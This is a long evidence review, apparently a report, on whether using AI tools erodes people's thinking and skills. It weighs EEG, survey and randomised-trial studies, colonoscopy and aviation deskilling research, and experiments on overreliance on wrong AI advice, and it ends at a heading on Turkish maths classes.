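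Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, raised a similar doubt with Scientific American, saying that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one. He was also puzzled that connectivity rose among the people who switched to ChatGPT. If using the tool simply made brains less active, connectivity should have fallen. Kosmyna thinks the order may matter, and that people may get more from a chatbot after they have done the work themselves. Only about nine people switched in each direction, which is too few to tell whether she is right.

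Even the memory result from this session is unclear. According to Stanković and colleagues, the preprint reports in its results section that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but reports the opposite in its discussion.

No replication of the MIT study seems to have been published as of late 2026, and *PAUSE* (2026), a September paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, still describes the study as a preprint. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* describes a related randomised trial that is planned but does not repeat the MIT design. College students will work alone in a quiet room on a writing task adapted from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and one of the trial's two main outcomes is how well they write.

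### Gerlich: two self-descriptions and an arrow between them

Gerlich's *AI tools in society* (2025) combines a questionnaire with interviews. People who reported using AI tools more tended to report less critical thinking, and cognitive offloading appeared to account for much of the link. Younger participants depended more on AI and reported less critical thinking than older ones. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard's summary of the study, interviewees with more education were more aware of the drawbacks of relying on AI.

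The argument that AI causes the lower scores rests on mediation analysis, a method that estimates how much of a correlation between two things runs through a third. Here the proposed chain is

AI use → offloading → less critical thinking.

The trouble is that the same numbers can fit the chain in reverse. Suppose the correlation between AI use and offloading is 0.7, and the correlation between offloading and critical thinking is −0.7. In a simple linear model, the chain above then implies a correlation between AI use and critical thinking of

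0.7 × (−0.7) = −0.49.

The influence could also run the other way. People who dislike demanding thought may hand over more of it, and people who like handing things over may be the ones who take up AI. Multiplying the same two correlations would again give −0.49. Even strong correlations in a one-off survey cannot show which came first.

Age could also produce a negative correlation across the whole sample, even if AI has no effect. This would happen if younger adults use more AI and would have rated themselves as less critical thinkers anyway. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for every difference between people who use a new technology heavily and people who don't. The self-ratings are also a weakness, since careful thinkers may be more aware of their lapses than careless ones.

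Gerlich's explanation is still plausible, and a survey is a reasonable way to find out whether there is anything to investigate. But he has no earlier measurement of the same people, so he can't show that their ability to think has declined.

### Lee: doing less work is not the same as being able to do less

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed more than 300 people who use AI in office and other knowledge work. Participants described times they had used it and judged how much critical thinking they had done. Those with more confidence in the AI tended to report less critical thinking.

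They also reported a change in the kind of thinking. People put effort into writing a good request, checking the facts in the answer and fitting it into their own work, instead of producing material themselves. They were more likely to think critically when mistakes could have serious consequences, such as legal ones. People seem to be deciding when thinking is worth the effort rather than losing the ability to do it, though they may decide badly.

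The paper's subtitle accurately refers to "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort". A lawyer who lets AI draft a routine letter will report less effort, which is why she uses it. To find out whether she has become a worse lawyer, someone would have to ask her to draft a letter without AI and compare it with one she wrote earlier.

Putting in less effort could still make people less able if they stop practising. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility in their introduction, drawing on an older argument about automation. When machines handle routine cases, people lose the practice they need for difficult ones and may be left "atrophied and unprepared". The survey did not test this, but the technology news site 404 Media put those three words in a headline as a finding of the study.

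### From "weakest connectivity" to "rotting our brains"

Some headlines about the MIT study have been more alarming than the articles beneath them. Chow noted in *TIME* that the study was small and had not been peer reviewed, but the article ran under a headline that ChatGPT may be eroding critical thinking skills, which the experiment did not test. PsyPost republished Kovanovic and Marrone's (2025) critique of the study as *ChatGPT and "cognitive debt"*, with a subtitle suggesting that AI could be damaging people's capacity to think.

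Kosmyna and her co-author Eugene Hauptmann tried to stop this early. In an online FAQ (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025), they answer "No!" to the question of whether AI is making people "dumber" and ask journalists not to use "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted this request on 21 June, eleven days after the preprint appeared. Kosmyna and Hauptmann later added "brain scans", "terrifying findings" and other expressions to the list. They also complain that many people used AI to summarise the paper.

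"Your Brain on ChatGPT" is partly responsible for how it has been misread, though. It uses the memorable phrase "cognitive debt" for something a few essays can hardly establish. Its abstract also concludes that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", which treats weaker connectivity as worse performance. Kosmyna warned against that interpretation in interviews.

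Researchers have also distorted the study. *Prober.ai* (2026), a paper about a writing tool, reports that the effect persisted even when participants were told to use ChatGPT as a "thinking partner", but none of the three groups in the MIT study was given that instruction. The MIT trial that Gyauch-Lewis and Moran cited to support their "brain-rotting" claim appears to be the same study.

By October 2026 the claim had lost nearly all its qualifications. Nguyen's essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), *New study suggests brain function reduced by LLM use*, opens with "A new MIT study found that AI is rotting our brains". The experiment the essay describes matches Kosmyna's, which was 16 months old by then.

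| The IAI article | What Kosmyna and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| AI is "rotting our brains" | Electrical activity during essays of 20 minutes, not brain damage or a loss of general ability |
| Essays written with ChatGPT were worse than those written with a search engine | Teachers and an AI judge scored the essays, but Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that ChatGPT made performance worse |
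| People were afterwards disconnected from their ability to think without AI | Lower alpha and beta connectivity among the former ChatGPT users in the 18-person session |
| AI leaves people more certain of their own arguments | Ownership of the essay and satisfaction with it, neither of which is certainty |

Nguyen spends most of the essay arguing that universities and journals reward polished, AI-written papers, so researchers can build careers while doing less of their own thinking. This claim about incentives could be true whatever the EEG readings mean, but the MIT experiment provides no evidence for it.

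### Careful summaries, and the case for more alarm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept its output too readily, but notes that the research is still new and treats the question as open. Rosen (2026), in the *Science News* article *Is AI making us dumber?*, answers "Maybe not" in the headline but adds that "our skills are at risk". The article's summary distinguishes AI that replaces effort, which can weaken learning, from tools that guide people instead of answering for them.

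In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI developers and safety researchers are neglecting two risks, deskilling and addiction. Despite the title, they are not mainly trying to prove that brains are rotting. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only ten with threats to cognition or mental health. Two of those were about addiction and none about deskilling.

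They suggest several reasons for the neglect. A company can spot a racist or violent answer in a single reply, but a slow loss of skill would appear only over many conversations, if it appeared in the records at all. Developers also have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. This is a good argument against waiting for conclusive proof, because a shortage of evidence is not very reassuring if the harm builds slowly and the companies with the most data don't look for it.

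Their count probably exaggerates the neglect, because a search of AI conferences misses work in medical, psychology and education journals. A risk can also be neglected without being large. For evidence of harm they rely partly on Gerlich, Lee and Kosmyna, and they describe Gerlich's correlation as a "negative impact" of depending on AI. Later they concede that most of the research consists of one-off surveys based on self-reports, which make it hard to separate AI's effect from other causes. Their better evidence comes from trials with adults and a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

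The evidence on AI addiction has similar weaknesses. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which those who spent more time using it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This may be partly because lonely people seek out chatbots. The main international diagnostic manuals do not recognise AI addiction as a disorder, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that there are no good data on how common it might be.

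They would like assistants to ask users more questions, suggest breaks and, for the most vulnerable people, enforce time limits. To illustrate the first idea, they gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 a short instruction to protect the user's thinking skills, then tried three sample requests. When asked for a recipe, the model normally gave a long answer straight away. With the instruction, it first asked questions that would prompt the user to check the fridge. They did not test whether this helped anyone think better.

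## Do people perform worse without AI after they have used it?

Adults who have just used AI for a task often do somewhat worse when it is taken away than adults who worked without it throughout. Randomised trials have found this for fractions, reading questions and programming, although a trial in which the assistant gave full answers only on request found no clear difference. The most likely reason is that people practise less when AI does the work. The trials do not show that AI took away an ability people already had.

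### Three experiments with fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, which increased from one step to three. The researchers randomly assigned 191 to have GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so these participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on the score.

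People who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the comparison group. But the exclusions in this experiment removed far more weak performers from the comparison group than from the AI group. In the worst case, where none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, this would explain the whole gap, because the full AI group would have scored about 55% and the full comparison group about 54%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the 17-point gap is weak evidence that using AI lowered people's scores.

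The second experiment fixed this with a pretest. Before anyone had AI, 667 new participants tried three easy problems. The researchers excluded those who solved none and those who failed an attention check, which removed 41 people from each group. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. Each person had three final problems, so the AI group had about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people.

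Even this gap may be partly due to memory, because one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem. People in the comparison group had tried to work it out a few minutes earlier, while many in the AI group had only asked for the answer.

In the third experiment, participants read two short texts on a subject such as esports or road building and chose how the second text's author would respond to the first text. They answered five practice questions, with or without AI, and then three more without it. The gap was 13 points, larger than in the second fraction experiment, but the estimate is less precise because it comes from 168 people.

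| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, comparison group | Skipped after AI | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and they account for about half of each gap. Some people who skipped a problem may have been able to solve it but unwilling to try. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence, and suggest that people find ordinary effort harder to bear after getting answers in seconds. But the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second and largest experiment. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping, so they might have persisted longer in an exam or at work.

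### People who asked for the answer

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Those who mostly asked for answers did worst on the final problems and were the only ones whose scores fell from the pretest.

| Use of AI during practice | People | Final problems solved | Change from pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
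| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Comparison group, no access | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

People chose how to use the assistant, and someone who is tired, bored or in a hurry is more likely both to ask for answers and to give up later. The groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems can't measure patience well. The comparison therefore doesn't show that asking for answers causes the harm or that asking for hints is safe.

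The people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the comparison group. Neither group used AI, so it can't explain the difference. Those who ignored the assistant were probably more motivated or better at fractions, although with only 37 of them, some of the difference may be chance. The gap between the comparison group and the people who asked for answers is also 12 points, so existing differences between the people in those groups could account for all of it.

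A fair test would compare people who asked for answers with people in the comparison group who would have asked if they could, but nobody knows who in the comparison group would have asked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these results are "not necessarily causal".

### Less practice or lost ability?

AI users can score lower than the comparison group because they got worse, or only because the comparison group improved with practice. To tell which, researchers need either an equally difficult test beforehand or a third group that spends the 15 minutes on something unrelated, such as watching a film. If AI users scored lower than the film watchers, AI would have done harm beyond replacing practice. Liu and colleagues had no such group, and their pretest was easier than the final test because it had only one-step problems. The 11-point fall among people who asked for answers therefore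 doesn't show that they lost skill.

An experiment with logic puzzles comes closer to separating the two. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 adults to put six objects in order using a set of clues. Everyone worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object and cost at most a few cents. The researchers randomly varied the price to see what happened when help was cheap.

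All the groups improved. By the end, people who never had help were placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 for those offered expensive help and 1.32 for those offered cheap help. In the final round the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, 20 seconds longer than people who had never had help. The evidence that people offered help improved less overall is weak, because chance could fairly easily produce a difference of that size, but the results show no sign that ability fell below its starting level.

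Wu and colleagues also found that people gained more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. The number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for that share and for initial ability. This is again a correlation, because people chose when to ask, but it fits the idea that missing practice is what matters.

### "10 minutes is all it takes"

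After the study passed peer review, Liu presented it at a conference in San Francisco in October 2026. Live Science covered it in *10 minutes is all it takes* and wrote in the headline that 10 minutes of AI assistance is enough to "erode your motivation".

The duration is roughly right, since each experiment lasted 13 to 15 minutes including the final problems. "Erode your motivation" is much less well supported. It rests on how often people skipped problems, and in the largest experiment chance could explain the difference in skipping. All three experiments are compatible with a small effect on persistence, but "erode" suggests a lasting change, and nobody tested the participants again even an hour later. Liu was more careful when she told the site that people "may" develop less robust abilities if AI "routinely removes that struggle".

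### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people on work closer to their job. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code with Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

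The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74, far larger than in the fraction experiments, though a trial this small can't measure it precisely. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. All of them completed both tasks, while four people without AI ran out of time.

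The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught people how Trio works. None of the programmers knew Trio before the trial, so those with AI learned less of it rather than losing a skill they already had.

By watching recordings of people's screens, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

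| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to check or fix code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
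| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI. This is encouraging, but the 86% comes from two people. Poor understanding may also explain both how people used AI and how they scored. A programmer who doesn't understand the library is more likely to paste in the same error repeatedly, and will do badly on the quiz for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish that how people used AI caused the differences in what they learned.

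Participants secretly using AI is a problem for online research in general. In the first pilot study for this trial, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. Liu and colleagues also asked people not to use AI, but some may have done so anyway. If some of the comparison group used AI during practice, the experiments would tend to understate its effect.

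### Telling people what they are handing over

If people do worse because they ask AI for too many answers, a designer could stop the assistant from giving them or try to change what people ask for. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports a trial of the second approach with 704 British adults, run in August 2026 and published the following month. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI.

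After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback because it prompts people to think about their own thinking. The message did not tell anyone to use AI less, and the assistant still gave the full answer to anyone who asked.

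People who saw the messages asked for complete answers on about 12% of problems, compared with 17% for AI users who didn't see them. They solved about 66% of the test questions, compared with 60% for the other group. The improvement was statistically significant in the one-sided analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which checked only for a benefit. But the confidence interval for the odds of a correct answer ranges from 2% lower to more than twice as high, so the benefit could be anything from nothing to quite large.

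The researchers also tried rewarding effort. A correct answer earned 10 points if people worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate step, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. This made people use the assistant less overall, but it did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. The points had no cash value, so real money might work better.

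This trial gives better evidence than comparing people who chose to ask for hints with people who chose to ask for answers, because the researchers assigned the messages at random. Still, it shows only that the messages changed behaviour and scores. Part of the rise in scores may have come from the messages making people try harder on the test, rather than from the extra practice.

The messages brought people back to roughly the level of those who had never had AI, who solved 65%. People who had AI but got neither the messages nor the points solved 62%, which was not significantly different from the group without AI.

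The later trial's result is compatible with Liu's, although the two appear to conflict. The later trial had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Liu's second experiment. Its assistant also gave hints by default, and fewer than 40% of people with ordinary access ever asked for a complete answer, whereas in Liu's second experiment 61% used AI mainly for answers. Having to ask explicitly may be enough of a nuisance that some people do the problem themselves.

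### How long does it last?

All of these trials tested people straight after they had used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes ways to test whether people can still check information after working with AI, notes that neither the Liu results nor the Shen and Tamkin results establish a lasting loss of skill. The gap might close after a night's sleep or a few problems done by hand, or it might grow if people skip practice every day. Researchers could find out by testing both groups again a week later, then giving the AI group 15 minutes of unaided practice to see whether they catch up. If they do, 15 minutes of practice is enough to make up for what they lost by using AI.

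Not all studies with longer intervals or more realistic work find harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites one trial in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI, and another in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. In the paper's own trial, undergraduates who had used AI to study still had an advantage a week later, though a smaller one. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (AEA RCT Registry) describes a design in which lawyers repeat their drafting tasks after three months, a much longer interval than usual.

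### Does the skill matter if AI is always there?

People solved more practice problems with AI than they could alone. One can argue that their unaided score doesn't matter if they will always have AI. Most adults can't work out a square root by hand, for example, and hardly any are worse off for it.

The argument is strongest for routine work with answers that are easy to check. It is weaker when a person has to notice AI's mistakes, because finding errors was what Shen and Tamkin's AI users were worst at. As AI improves, it will make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may take more skill to recognise. The argument also fails for skills that people need in order to learn something else, such as fractions, which they need for algebra.

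In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four programmers who had AI write all their code finished an average of 2.5 minutes sooner than the seven who asked it only about concepts, but scored 39% on the quiz instead of 65%. Having AI write everything was sensible for code they would never look at again. But if they had to maintain the code for a year, spending another 2.5 minutes to understand it would have been worthwhile, assuming the difference in scores came from how they used AI.

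## Do professionals who work with AI lose skill or stop checking its answers?

In experiments, professionals often accept AI's mistakes, including many they would probably have caught on their own. The evidence that they lose skill is weaker. One study of experienced doctors found that their unaided performance fell after AI was introduced, but two similar studies found no decline. The short trials with fractions and logic puzzles can't show whether professionals lose skill, because few of the participants had a professional skill to lose.

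### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of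 648 (22.4%) after.

The fall is six percentage points, or six fewer patients in every hundred, which is a relative fall of about a fifth (6.0 ÷ 28.4 ≈ 0.21). Some summaries call it "6%", which makes it sound much smaller. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote in a letter to the same journal that performance "fell by 6.0%", and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes "a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy". "Accuracy" is also the wrong word, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period.

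### What else changed in Poland

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

The doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection of the bowel took.

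The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, more than without AI in the same months but less than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that lost skill may also have lowered detection without AI in many earlier trials, making AI look more useful than it is. But if patients in early 2022 had fewer adenomas, or if doctors were rushed, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

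In their letter, Van de Sande and colleagues suggested instead that when software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. But Levartovsky and Kopylov, two Israeli doctors, worried that doctors might be waiting for the software's markings instead of searching systematically, and that trainees might never learn to search well.

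In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real. Even if it is, the doctors may not have lost skill. A doctor who is used to prompts may look less carefully without them but still be able to search as well as before when she makes the effort. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that overreliance was probably part of the reason.

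### No decline in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than the share in which the doctor found an adenoma. AI raised this share from 31.9% to 39.5% among inexperienced doctors but made no clear difference among experienced ones. When the doctors went back to working without AI, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start.

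*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered three years at a single Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even without AI.

| Study | Examinations analysed | When doctors worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
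| Budzyń and colleagues | 1,443, all without AI | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 5,013, about a third with AI | After AI was gone | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | 4,712, half with AI | In some rooms, while using AI in others | No decline over three years |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline may disappear once they stop using it. But AI use on other days cannot be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also used AI throughout and showed no decline.

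Neither later study rules out a loss of skill. For experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Japanese doctors gained three years of experience, which could hide some loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the Japanese results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also misreports the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced doctors. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura acknowledges that the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions.

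There is even less direct evidence from other specialties. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases for studies of doctors' unaided performance after using AI, and found only the Polish one. The search missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

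### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Aviation has a longer record, because autopilots have done most of the flying on airliners for decades. In a study published in 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often, but it shows that long experience does not preserve manual flying skill without regular practice.

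Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their hand flying was rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. AI assistants mostly take over mental tasks, so the second finding may be more relevant to office workers and doctors than the first.

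The danger became clear in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. That November it issued a rule requiring simulator training in manual flying, including how to handle stalls and unreliable speed readings, and gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

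Flying became much safer over the decades as automation spread, so regulators had good reason to keep the autopilot and require pilots to practice without it. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals do something similar by scheduling periods when doctors work without AI and separately checking how well they perform with and without it.

### How often people accept wrong advice

To measure overreliance, researchers give people wrong advice and estimate how often they accept it in cases they would have got right alone:

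overreliance = (share right alone − share right with wrong advice) ÷ share right alone

Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 cases right alone, but only 50 when AI gives her the wrong answer in every case. With the AI's advice, she gets 30 fewer cases right than the 80 she got alone, so her overreliance rate is 37.5%.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, readers therefore missed about 45% of these cancers that they would otherwise have found. They apparently took the absence of a mark to mean that there was no cancer.

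Training does not reliably prevent professionals from being misled by AI errors. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model about six written cases. For half of the doctors, the model's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

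Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave did the best-known work on this problem outside medicine. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer with hardly any scrutiny, in place of one's own judgement. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

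*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could consult an AI assistant that researchers had set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Access to correct advice improved people's scores, but access to wrong advice lowered them below the scores of people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

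These experiments show that people can rely too much on AI, but not how often they do so at work. Researchers include many AI errors to have enough to study. In a mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, the simulated AI was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than real systems are. Rarer errors do less harm in total, though people who rarely see errors may also be less likely to notice them.

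In another experiment described by Sánchez, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers than by using their own judgement, so habitually distrusting AI is not a remedy for relying on it too much.

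### Why people may not notice

People who overestimate how well they did with AI have less reason to check its answers. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than earlier test takers who had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. People were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the three-point gain is less certain than the four-point overestimate.

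People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's programmers thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people to write professional briefs with AI. A randomly chosen group used a version that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before it produced a draft. They wrote better briefs and seemed to remember the topic better three days later, but they rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. A company that chooses AI tools by user satisfaction might therefore pick one that leads to worse work.

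### More cancers found with AI

AI can improve patient care even if doctors sometimes accept its mistakes. The best evidence is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, so most needed one radiologist instead of two. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in the final results (*The Lancet*, January 2026) that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

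These percentages count cancers found at screening as a share of all cancers found either then or before the next screening. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, and another 1.55 appeared later:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

Without AI, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. The AI group had no more false alarms than the group without AI. Sánchez also reports that, in earlier results from the trial, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

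The benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused harm later, but others might never have. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or test whether radiologists became worse at reading mammograms without AI.

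### When a lost skill matters

Suppose radiologists find 74% of cancers before AI and 80% with it, but after some years find only 68% when it is switched off. If AI is unavailable for 1% of examinations, the average is

0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 68% ≈ 79.9%

Patients as a whole are still much better off than before AI, and would be worse off only if it were unavailable more than half the time. But women screened during an outage would be worse off than if their hospital had never adopted AI, unless the hospital postponed their appointments. Losing AI does not always cause a decline. During outages, the customer-support agents in the American study still worked faster than they had before AI.

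Taken at face value, the Polish figures are more worrying than this example, because doctors found fewer adenomas even with AI than they had before the software arrived. After it arrived, they found more with AI than without it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre therefore misread the study as indicating that "AI still spots more cancers overall".

A decline in skill also matters when AI is in use but makes a mistake. Suppose AI fails to mark ten of 100 cancers. If radiologists behaved like the British readers, they would find about seven of those ten without AI but only four with it. Patients would then benefit only if AI helped radiologists find more than three extra cancers among the other 90. The Swedish results include any such losses, so the higher detection rate is a net gain.

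Unfamiliar cases are harder to allow for, because AI can do badly for a small group without changing the average much. Pedersen and colleagues note that people with inflammatory bowel disease can have abnormal tissue unlike the examples used to train the detection software. If only one patient in 50 has such a condition, AI could miss most of their growths and the hospital's overall results could still look good. These patients depend on a doctor who can still search for growths without AI prompts.

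Skilled doctors cannot catch every AI failure, however. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how often it failed.

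## Are students learning less because of AI?

Students who let a chatbot do their exercises tend to learn less from them. In several trials, though, students learned more with AI tutors that made them do the work themselves. There is much less evidence on whether AI has harmed a whole generation. Reading scores in rich countries have fallen sharply, but about half of the past decade's decline happened before ChatGPT was released.

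### Two chatbots in Turkish maths classes

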